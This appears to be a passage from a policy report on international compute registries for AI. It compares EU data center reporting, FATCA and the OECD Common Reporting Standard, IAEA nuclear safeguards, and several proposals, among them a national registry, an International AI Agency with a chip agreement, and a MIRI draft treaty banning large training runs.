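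Parliament could add a reporting duty, since the law is still at an early stage. Its two lead negotiators presented a draft report on November 11. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) lists the priorities as infrastructure, common standards for sovereign cloud services and investment. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption. Lawmakers who want to triple the EU's data center capacity may be reluctant to give operators another reporting duty.

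### The EU as a small international registry

Of the EU's two registers, only the data center database resembles an international registry built from national reports. Under the AI Act, model developers notify the Commission directly, and the Commission can fine them without going through a national government. An international registry structured like the AI Act's would require participating states to give substantial power to a central body.

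The database has several features that an international version could copy. All operators answer the same questions in the same units. Because operators can file directly, a government cannot hold up the project by failing to build its own system. Each state sees its own sites, a central office sees all of them, and the public sees totals, which might make it easier for governments to take part. States can also ask for more than the common minimum, as Germany does. EUDCA, the European data center association, warns its members that they need to know the national rules as well as the EU ones.

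The AI Act also avoids the problem of differing national thresholds, because the Commission can change the figure for all member states at once.

The EU has other advantages that would be difficult to reproduce elsewhere. An EU regulation binds companies in every member state without further national legislation, and the Commission can take a government that fails to carry out EU law to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. The United States, China and Malaysia accept no common court with such powers. EU members also have little reason to fear what their neighbors would do with data center statistics, whereas governments treat AI computing power as a matter of national security.

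Even with these advantages, about two-thirds of data centers were missing from the first round. An international registry that required more sensitive information, with no court to enforce its rules, could easily do worse. But it would have far fewer sites to pursue. The EU sought reports from roughly 2,200 centers in its first year, most of them small, whereas a registry of the largest training runs could begin with the sites above 50 megawatts. Its staff could contact each operator individually and would notice if one failed to answer.

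The smaller number would not help much if a government told its operators not to report. An EU operator has to file even if its own government has built no reporting system, because the duty comes from EU law. An international registry could not impose that duty on companies outside the EU, and if a host state withdrew, its operators could stop reporting.

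## Two precedents: bank-account reporting and nuclear safeguards

The EU can take a government that ignores its reporting rules to court, but two worldwide reporting systems operate without such a court. Tax authorities in more than a hundred countries and territories send one another records of foreigners' bank accounts, and nearly every country reports its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In both systems, companies usually report to an authority in their own country, which passes the records on. A compute registry built from host states' reports would work the same way.

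### How an American law became a common standard

The US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010 to find Americans who hid income abroad. According to the US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act*, the law requires foreign banks and other financial institutions to report accounts held by US taxpayers, or by foreign entities in which US taxpayers have a substantial stake. The reports go to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Congress had little power over a foreign bank with no American branch, but it could control payments from the United States to that bank. *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that payers must withhold 30% of certain payments to a foreign institution unless the institution or its country has agreed to report.

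Complying could break privacy law at home for many banks, because it meant sending customer records to a foreign tax agency. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom negotiated a solution. They issued a joint statement with the United States in February 2012, and the Treasury published a model agreement that July. FM Magazine's *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion* describes a framework in which banks report to their own tax authority, which then sends the data to the IRS. Under a later alternative, Model 2, banks report to the IRS directly. By October 2018, GAO counted 99 jurisdictions using the first model and 14 using the second.

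The threat appears to have worked. Most of the agreements on the Treasury's list carry the date June 30, 2014, the day before withholding began. The Treasury treated a country as covered once the two sides agreed on terms, so banks did not have to wait for their parliaments to approve the agreements. Malaysia's agreement counted from June 30, 2014, but entered into force only in October 2022. China and Indonesia are listed with agreements "in substance" that neither has signed. All five countries where the November 2026 export rule requires a license for advanced chips have a FATCA agreement of some kind.

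The five European governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers, and they had agreed to work on common standards with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. An OECD committee approved the Common Reporting Standard in January 2014. More than 60 jurisdictions had committed to it by July, when the OECD published the full text in *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2014). About 100 had committed by the end of the year, and the first of them exchanged data in 2017, seven years after Congress passed FATCA.

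The OECD borrowed heavily from the American system, including the design of the network that carries the data. FATCA requires banks to find Americans, including citizens who live abroad. The main change in the OECD's Common Reporting Standard is that banks must establish where each customer is resident for tax purposes and report nearly all the non-residents. Each report goes to the country where the customer lives.

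### What governments exchange and how they protect it

Every bank reports the same facts in the same format once a year. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2014) sets out the details of the account holder, and Mondaq's *CRS 2.0 And CARF Explained* lists the financial data:

- the holder's name, address, country of tax residence and taxpayer number, plus date and place of birth for individuals;
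- for certain companies and trusts, the same details about the people who control them;
- the name of the bank and the account number;
- the balance on December 31 and the income paid during the year.

A participating government has to write the reporting duties into its own law. It also needs a legal basis for sending data abroad, and most use a multilateral tax convention together with a shared administrative agreement. Each government exchanges data only with partners that want it and can protect it. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), China sent data to 52 partners in 2018 and 81 in 2025. Türkiye sent data to one partner in each of 2018 and 2019, and to 86 in 2025.

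The OECD's count includes cases where a country had the law in place but its banks found no accounts to report for a particular partner. These nil returns would be valuable in a compute registry because they would distinguish a year without large runs from a lapsed reporting duty like the American one. The tax system also has a category for places with nothing to report. Reviewers established that the Pacific states of Nauru and Niue have no financial institutions covered by the standard, so nobody treats their lack of reports as evasion.

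Experts assess how well each government protects data before it may receive any, and they assess it again later. A government with serious weaknesses has to fix them before it can receive more. Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024 and suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards. But confidentiality can lead to duplicate reporting. American law generally bars the IRS from sharing what taxpayers declare under FATCA with the Treasury's own financial-crime unit. GAO found that close to 75% of people who reported foreign assets on their tax returns for 2015 and 2016 therefore also filed a separate form with that unit. A government that promised developers the same confidentiality might have to ask them for the same facts twice.

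Most participants have the right laws, but fewer apply them well. The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that 97% of the 118 jurisdictions assessed had a legal framework fully or substantially in line with the standard. Reviewers had examined practice in 108 jurisdictions and found 68 on track, 19 in need of substantial improvement and 21 with fundamental deficiencies. The table of exchanges lists 69 partners for Russia in 2021 and "no data" for every year since.

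### Offshore deposits and the American absence

In 2024, governments exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. They attribute at least €135 billion in additional revenue since 2009 to exchanges of tax information, including €48 billion in developing countries. These revenue figures include money from voluntary disclosure programs and offshore investigations and cover years before the reporting standard existed, so they do not measure the standard's effect.

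Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, estimated that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centers by 11.5%. They used Bank for International Settlements data on deposits that residents of one country hold in another. Countries wrote the standard into law at different times, which let the economists compare deposits before and after. An OECD working paper by O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019) linked the start of automatic exchange of account information to a fall of about 22% in such deposits. Neither figure shows how much of the money its owners declared to a tax authority. Some may have gone into property or other assets that banks do not report, and deposit statistics can record a shell company's country in place of its owner's.

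Casi and colleagues also found signs that some deposits moved to the United States, which never adopted the standard. The United States receives data on its own taxpayers under FATCA. In the reciprocal version of the agreements, it acknowledges that it should provide equivalent data and promises to pursue the necessary regulations and legislation. GAO lists changes that Congress would have to make before the United States could join the standard, such as requiring American banks to report the foreign owners of certain companies and the balances of all accounts held by foreign residents. GAO also explains that Congress has had little reason to act because joining would give the IRS no additional information on American taxpayers, and if the standard replaced FATCA, the IRS would lose information on the accounts of citizens living abroad.

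The same choice could do more damage to a compute registry. People can keep deposits in many countries besides the United States, but American companies own most of the data centers large enough for a major training run, according to the estimate Egan and Heim used.

### How closely the export rule resembles FATCA

The November 2026 export rule uses the same basic method as FATCA. The United States controls access to something foreign companies need, American payments in 2014 and American chips now, and makes them investigate their customers to keep that access. The National Law Review adds that a supplier shipping chips without a license must tell the data center receiving them to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks.

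| | FATCA | Common Reporting Standard | November 2026 export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | US citizens and residents with foreign accounts | Customers who live in another participating country | Customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Who gets the records | The IRS, usually through the bank's own government | The customer's country of residence | The supplier; BIS sees them in license applications or investigations |
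| Pressure to comply | 30% withheld from certain payments | Peer review and the loss of incoming data | Loss of future chip supplies |
| Effect on the customer | Keeps the account but may owe tax | Keeps the account but may owe tax | May lose access to the chips |

FATCA suggests that a reporting rule can lead companies to turn customers away. Tax advisers and Americans in several countries told GAO that banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones, because the profit on an ordinary customer did not cover the cost and the risk of a mistake. In one case, a bank accepted Americans only if they had more than $500,000. GAO cautions that it cannot generalize from these reports, which came from interviews and focus groups. A data center with a small customer partly owned by a Chinese investor faces a similar calculation, and it might refuse customers whom the rule doesn't cover.

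Compute reporting differs from bank-account reporting first in the data. A bank cannot run an account without knowing the holder and the balance, so FATCA and the standard mostly required banks to pass on facts they already had. The exception was the American taxpayer number, which foreign banks had no business reason to collect. It was missing or wrong in many reports, and the IRS had difficulty matching them to tax returns. A cloud provider, like a bank, already has the facts to report in its billing records, but a colocation operator does not.

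Bank-account reporting also raises revenue. A tax authority that receives a list of its residents' foreign accounts can bill them for unpaid tax, which gave governments that had lost tax to offshore centers a reason to press for the standard. A finance ministry earns nothing from learning that a developer in another country used 10^26 FLOP. Malaysia's main gain from collecting chip records is better relations with Washington, and a host state that is not under US pressure may see only the burden.

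A bank customer reported under FATCA keeps the account and pays the tax due, so the customer has less to lose by being honest than a Chinese developer that may be refused service. FATCA also targeted American taxpayers, whom other governments had little reason to protect, whereas the export rule targets companies that the Chinese government wants to succeed.

### What the bank system suggests for compute

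Some parts of the bank model would still apply to compute. Under the standard, a government requires its own companies to report and then forwards the data, an arrangement that would suit Malaysia better than the present one. Under a compute version of the reciprocal FATCA agreement, Malaysian operators would report to a Malaysian ministry, the ministry would pass the relevant entries to BIS, and BIS would give Malaysia the shipment records it has asked for.

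A registry would have to begin with facts that companies already record, such as chip-hours billed, and place other reporting duties on the tenant or developer that has the information. It would also need a single identifier for each company from the start, like the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier that financial regulators already use. Without something like it, officials would face the same matching problem as the IRS, on a smaller scale but with better-hidden owners.

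Membership is a harder design question. The OECD did not ask developing countries without a financial center to join by a fixed date, and it has a process for identifying places that become important later. In 2025 it identified Morocco, which now has until 2028 to begin exchanges. A registry could treat new data center locations the same way. Countries that host nothing might still want the data. The Tax Justice Network (2014), a campaign group, criticized the OECD's model agreement because it let tax havens send data without receiving any, but had no equivalent provision for developing countries that wanted to receive data before they were able to send it. A compute registry that required countries to send data in order to receive it would exclude most of the world, since most countries have no large training runs to report.

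The standard also changes slowly. The OECD completed a set of amendments in 2023, and the first exchanges under them are due in 2027. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 plan to meet that date and 40 will take one to three years longer. If the computation needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year, the lower of the estimates cited earlier, it falls about 40-fold in four years. If a registry amended its threshold at the OECD's pace, each new threshold would be badly out of date by the time it took effect. Governments would need to agree in advance on a way to change the threshold without new national laws, as the EU has done for the AI Act.

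### IAEA safeguards and the material balance

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to establish that a state is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The committed states must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory. This duty depends on where the material is, not who owns it, and compute reporting by host states is based on the same principle.

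Each state runs its own accounting system. The operator of a plant measures the material, a national authority collects the figures, and the authority reports to the IAEA. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the central document, the physical inventory listing. It itemizes all the material in a facility or other accounting area by type, quantity, location and form, for example as pellets or powder. IAEA staff feed the listings into a calculation known as the material balance:

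**Unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,950. Its books should show 150 kilograms at the end. If a physical count finds 145, 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is less than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a state to make a bomb, so it might seem tolerable.

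Plutonium in a large plant is hard to measure because it passes through tanks and pipes as a liquid. If the plant's measurements were uncertain by 1% of the material passing through, the uncertainty would be about 80 kilograms, ten times the amount needed for a bomb. A discrepancy of 5 kilograms in the plant's balance would neither prove nor exclude a theft. Inspectors therefore make their own measurements, check the layout of the plant, and use seals and cameras so that material cannot leave unnoticed between counts. The problem is smaller at a power reactor because the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers. AI chips resemble these assemblies, and a registry could run the same balance on them.

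The IAEA also uses information beyond the balance. Krawec describes three streams: what the state provides, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports, satellite pictures and facts supplied by other states. Analysts compare them and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited its nuclear center at Tuwaitha regularly during the 1980s and found the declared material largely in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider access. Its inspectors discovered a large secret uranium enrichment program that relied mainly on electromagnets to separate the isotopes. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha,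 in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the distinction the IAEA now makes between verifying that a state's declarations are correct and verifying that they are complete. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on correctness, which was too narrow a check. A material balance does little to verify completeness, because uranium that was never recorded doesn't show up as missing.

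In 1997, the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its safeguards agreement. States that do so must declare much more than nuclear material:

- uranium mines and research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved;
- factories that make key equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges;
- exports of specialized equipment;
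- every building on a nuclear site.

Nuclear inspectors can visit places covered by a state's additional protocol at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enrichment. More than 140 states have an additional protocol in force.

Inspectors still need a government's consent to enter, and the agency cannot punish a refusal. Ansari lists this among the limits an equivalent body for AI would share. In 1993, North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites and announced it would leave the NPT. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Iran, where inspectors found violations but the consequences took decades to come.

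The equivalent of Iraq's secret program would be a data center that its government had never put on the register, filled with chips that had never passed through customs. Inspectors could find it only with rights like those the protocol added, extended to chip factories, suppliers of specialized parts and large buildings whose owners say they hold no AI chips. None of the national reporting rules described so far gives foreign inspectors any of these rights.

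### Euratom and ABACC

Two regional systems kept their own accounts and inspectors when they joined the global one. The Euratom treaty of 1957 gave the European Commission authority over civilian nuclear material in member states, more than a decade before the NPT. Plant operators report to the Commission, which can send inspectors into their plants. When the members without nuclear weapons prepared to join the NPT, they did not want to replace this system or to have every plant report twice. The Soviet Union, among others, objected that Europeans would be inspecting themselves.

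Under an agreement signed in 1973 and in force since 1977, the Commission collects the accounts and passes them to the IAEA, which keeps the right to make its own measurements and draw its own conclusions. The two organisations agreed in 1992 to share equipment and divide more of the work. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it had to build a national accounting and inspection system, and its new agreement with the IAEA took effect at the end of 2020.

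Argentina and Brazil started from a worse position. Both had enrichment programs outside full safeguards, neither had joined the NPT, and each had long suspected the other. In July 1991, they agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for it. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. That December, the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement under which ABACC sends its accounts to the IAEA, which verifies them independently. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, several years after they agreed to share accounts.

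ABACC is the more encouraging precedent for the hope that rivals such as the United States and China might exchange compute records before they sign a treaty. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Argentina and Brazil were already well on the way to reconciliation when they began inspecting each other's nuclear sites through the agency. Both had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and their presidents had visited each other's nuclear sites before the agency existed.

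Brazil also limited what inspectors could see. In 2004, it covered the centrifuges at its Resende plant with panels to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA agreed to verify the plant without a full view of the machines. Data center operators would raise the same objection about their customers' code, and a similar solution is available, since inspectors can count chips and read power meters without seeing what the chips compute.

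### Which nuclear tools could work for AI

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives a reason the nuclear model may not transfer to AI. An inspector can count centrifuges or detect traces of uranium without being as capable as the people who built the plant, but judging what an AI model can do may require abilities comparable to the model's own. This objection is strong against a body that would certify models as safe, but much weaker against a registry of chips and training runs, because an outsider can count chips and measure electricity use and chip-hours.

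Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI counterparts for models and for compute, and rated the technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility of each. Krawec discussed three of them in detail.

The easiest safeguards tool to copy is the agency's Open Source Information System, a database of public reports, trade news, scientific articles and social media posts. It updates twice a day and tags entries by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard them. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. For a registry, this would be the cheapest way to check that reports are complete, since staff could ask a host state about any new site that appears in building permits and shipping news but not in its report.

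Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more than they are required to, such as additional trade data or monthly instead of yearly reports. Developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and tests, and Krawec suggests adding summaries of the compute used to these.

The counterpart of the physical inventory listing is a confidential "hardware inventory report" for each data center, which would include its chips, servers, storage and cooling. Krawec gives it a low rating because it assumes a central body with the power to demand it. That seems too pessimistic, because governments can start compiling the lists without a central body, though one is necessary to compare them and send inspectors. Malaysia plans to collect the most important part of the list under its own law, and the IAEA receives inventories that national authorities have compiled.

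Euratom and ABACC suggest a way to join the parts. A group of states keeps one set of accounts, so that operators report once, and a wider body can verify the figures for itself. This outside check is essential because the Soviet objection to Euratom would otherwise apply to any group of allies that vouched for its own data centers.

The nuclear system also rests on a bargain that a compute registry could not copy. The NPT allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and the safeguards they accept are voluntary and limited. This does not defeat the system's purpose, which is to stop other countries from acquiring weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the United States and China are the two leading AI powers. A registry that exempted them would omit most of the runs it was created to record. The study suggests that a broad agreement could offer leading AI nations permanent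 seats or extra votes, which would give them more influence over the rules while keeping their data centers on the register.

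## Proposals for AI: national rules first or a treaty first

Giving the leading AI nations permanent seats in a common body assumes that the United States and China would join it. Researchers disagree about how governments could reach that point. Some want each government to register large models, training runs or chips under its own law, and then to align the national systems. Others want governments to agree on limits and inspections first, because they doubt that a national registry would ever show a rival country's training runs.

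### Four proposals that build on national rules

In July 2023, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published an early call for registration, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) pointed out that governments knew only what developers chose to tell them about the largest models. They proposed that each government keep its own registry, in which developers of models above a threshold would have to disclose, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the model and the data files. The threshold would be at or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a figure between the EU's threshold and the one in the 2023 American order.

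The proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. Customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, and a developer that skipped the registry could lose business before any official noticed. This would not work for models that a company keeps to itself. Hadfield and colleagues wanted many countries to set up registries but did not propose that governments exchange the entries.

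The following year, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a three-layer plan for linking national systems. In the first layer, developers would notify their own government before any training run larger than those already carried out. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized reports on how customers use the chips.

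In the second layer, an International AI Agency would write common standards and check that governments and companies followed them. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would start by exchanging test results and facts such as when a company plans to begin training. The agency would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the documents they promised, and later add remote monitoring and visits to data centers.

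The third layer, a "Secure Chips Agreement", would give countries a reason to take part. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of the most advanced chips to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. A country could import large numbers of these chips only if the agency had found that the country's rules met the standard. Since chips go out of date quickly, a country could not avoid this condition by stockpiling. The agreement would turn the kind of pressure Washington now puts on Malaysia into a written rule for every importer.

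Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would divide countries into those that may hold advanced chips and those that may not, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. The agreement would also reward smuggling and the development of rival chips. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

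*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote for Italy's 2024 G7 presidency, is closest to an international registry of chips and their users. The G7 countries would back a consortium, open to all states, that would keep a Global Compute Registry. Anyone with a large computing cluster in a member state would have to report its location, capacity and any change of possession. Owners would also have to report whom they gave access to, with proof of the user's identity and the type of use, such as training a general model.

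This duty falls on whoever possesses the cluster, so it would cover a tenant that brings its own chips into a colocation building. The weak point is the type of use, because an owner who leases out chips normally knows this only from what the customer says. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to report the FLOP of a run. It combines the two paths, since an international body would exist from the start but only national laws could oblige companies to report to it.

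Belfield names *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager and colleagues (2023), as the proposal most similar to an International AI Agency. Under this proposal, an international organization would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether each country properly oversees its AI companies, and national regulators would regulate the companies. Member states could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The proposal is modeled on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews how well governments fight money laundering.

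Under certification, governments would not have to show anyone their developers' secrets, but the international body would have a list of countries but no record of their training runs. Certifiers would have to check how well countries apply their laws as well as what the laws say, since many countries in the bank-account system have adequate legislation but apply it badly.

| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom |
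|---|---|---|---|
| National registry, 2023 | Developers above the threshold | Size, training methods, data and capabilities of each model | Their own government |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement, 2024 | Developers and data centers; chipmakers and sellers | Planned runs and chip use; chip transfers | Their own government; a chip registry shared by the member states |
| Global Compute Registry, 2024 | Owners of large clusters | Location, capacity, users and type of use | An international consortium |
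| Jurisdictional certification, 2023 | Governments | How well they oversee AI companies | An international organization |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Governments, for all companies on their territory | Every cluster above 16 H100s; planned runs above 10^22 FLOP | An international technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |

### The MIRI draft agreement

The last row of the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. They are meant to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The register of chips is meant to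 make this ban enforceable, and the draft is far stricter than a registry alone would need to be.

**Thresholds.** The draft sorts training by size:

- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is banned above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance reporting, approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free.

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the 2023 American order. On the earlier assumptions, 50,000 H100s would pass it in 16 hours. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above it, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute. Unlike the American order, their proposal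 specifies how to count operations. Developers count the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move any that were not already in a declared facility into one. It would then send the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The 16-H100 limit is equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of about 253,000. The remote-access limit in the American export rule is 47 times as high.

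Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within the country. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction. These entries would supply all the data needed for a material balance like those used in nuclear safeguards.

Sixteen H100s running at 35% of peak would take about three weeks to complete 10^22 operations and almost six years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 8-bit arithmetic and better utilization would cut these times to one week and two years. The owner of a cluster just below the limit could therefore cross the reporting threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the banned range. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer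 than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Owners could keep their chips and leave large data centers where they are, but they would have to accept continuous monitoring of what the chips compute. If the technical body could not confirm that a site was following the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive arrangements, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members may see this as unfair.

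Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the government would give the technical body access to the training code and data, plus an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run on site and in writing. A Norwegian developer planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would therefore need both American and Chinese approval.

**Inspections.** A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host government would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection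 goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. To compensate for the veto, the draft relies on the two powers' own intelligence services, which would receive all the technical body's information, and on protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

**Accession.** The draft has no article on how a state joins, but it creates a strong incentive to do so. Members could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. The commentary adds that members could stop renting chips to non-members. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

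Countries that joined the agreement would give up a good deal of control. The two council members could amend it for everyone by consensus. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. It would also remain exposed to "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, members would have to try other means, such as economic sanctions, before taking these actions. They could also take them against states that never joined.

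An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap (2023)*, has the same basic aim of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, built around a limit on computation. It also takes its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two years later, Scher and colleagues combined the limit on training with a chip register and restrictions on research, because they think a cap alone would fail as algorithms improve.

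### The case for national rules first

The argument for beginning at home has four premises:

1. A government can make companies on its territory report without asking any other government.
2. Officials learn from running such a system, and companies and regulators settle on a format.
3. Governments that hold reports will want to compare them, since each fears that others will attract developers with weaker rules.
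4. Access to advanced chips can bring in countries that would rather stay out.

The first premise has good support. BIS surveyed American developers within three months of the 2023 order, and the EU's duty to notify has been in effect since August 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready for their agreement. But a government can also drop a national rule on its own. Belfield expected existing structures to create pressure themselves to close loopholes and align standards. Four months after Belfield's paper appeared, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which much of the paper relied on.

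Hadfield and colleagues stress the second premise. They expected a registry to give the state a core of officials who understand large models and to help legislators target later rules more precisely. The EU's data center database supports their view. It had missing reports and impossible values, and such problems are better found in an energy survey than in an arms-control agreement. Companies may also help because, as Belfield notes, multinational developers do not want to give a dozen governments slightly different versions of the same information.

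The third premise is the weakest. A government may want to see its neighbors' reports on training runs without wanting to share its own. Tax authorities had revenue to gain from exchanging information, but exchanging reports on training runs would bring in none. American confidentiality law would also hinder sharing, even with allies.

The record on the fourth premise is mixed. BIS had the necessary leverage when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, but dropped the rule after partners and companies protested. The November 2026 rule applies the same leverage to fewer countries, and Malaysia has since asked Washington for a list of chip buyers. An importing country will probably accept conditions on chips if the conditions are narrow and it has no other supplier.

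All four premises also depend on frontier training remaining concentrated. Belfield projects that a leading run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and use 5 gigawatts of electricity, which only a handful of companies could afford, so governments could monitor just five to ten firms. Belfield admits the plan would be far less attractive if developers learned to train across many small sites or needed much less computation.

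### The case for a treaty first

Supporters of a treaty argue that national rules serve each country's own purposes. BIS looks for Chinese companies that rent American chips, Malaysia looks for chips under American control, and the EU looks for risky models on its own market. No government wrote its rules to let other countries learn what was being trained on its soil. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence (2020)*, an early proposal for an international AI organization, argues that domestic AI policies have large effects on other countries and that a body with binding powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce would suit the problem better.

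The resulting files will therefore omit the countries that matter most to each government. An agency of US allies would have good records of American and European runs and none from China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped large training alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are about a ban, and a registry can be useful without every country. But if it left out one of the two leading countries, its members could not use it to learn whether they were in a race.

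The third step is that a government can require companies to report under national law but exempt its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, or keep a project secret, and no other government has a right to object. Scher and colleagues expect that under voluntary declarations, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Only an international obligation with a right of access gives a rival grounds for confidence. This seems correct, and it is the strongest argument for putting a treaty first. The MIRI draft meets this requirement only in part, because of the veto over challenge inspections.

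The case for the MIRI draft also depends on the premise that governments must stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions (2026)* finds that the book defends its claim about the danger far more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt one now. Scher and colleagues do address the timing, arguing that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control its everyday use.

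Governments could create a registry without settling that dispute. They could sign a treaty that required only declarations and inspections, with no ban on training, and the three steps above would support it just as well. Much of the resistance to a treaty is resistance to a halt, and a reporting treaty would require less.

### Delay and lateness

Treaty supporters can argue that national registries will delay an agreement. A government with its own registry may feel that it has dealt with the problem, and its officials and companies will defend the format they know. Scher and colleagues warn that more chips spread around the world with every year of delay, and that large secret government facilities, which they think probably did not exist in 2025, may appear once states understand the stakes. They also object to counting only new chips, as the American shipment reports do, because they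 think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon makes that number a small share of the total.

The last point matters more for a ban than for a registry. If the banned range starts at 10^24 FLOP, a few thousand forgotten chips are a serious gap. On the usual assumptions, 5,000 older H100s would complete a run of that size in about a week, but would need almost two years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

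The answer to the rest of the charge comes partly from the MIRI draft itself. An appendix sketches how governments might get from the present to the full agreement, though Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

- In the first stage, the United States and China track chips and research at home and make limited declarations.
- In the second, they exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centers. They also notify each other before major training runs. Other countries begin voluntary disclosures in the same format.
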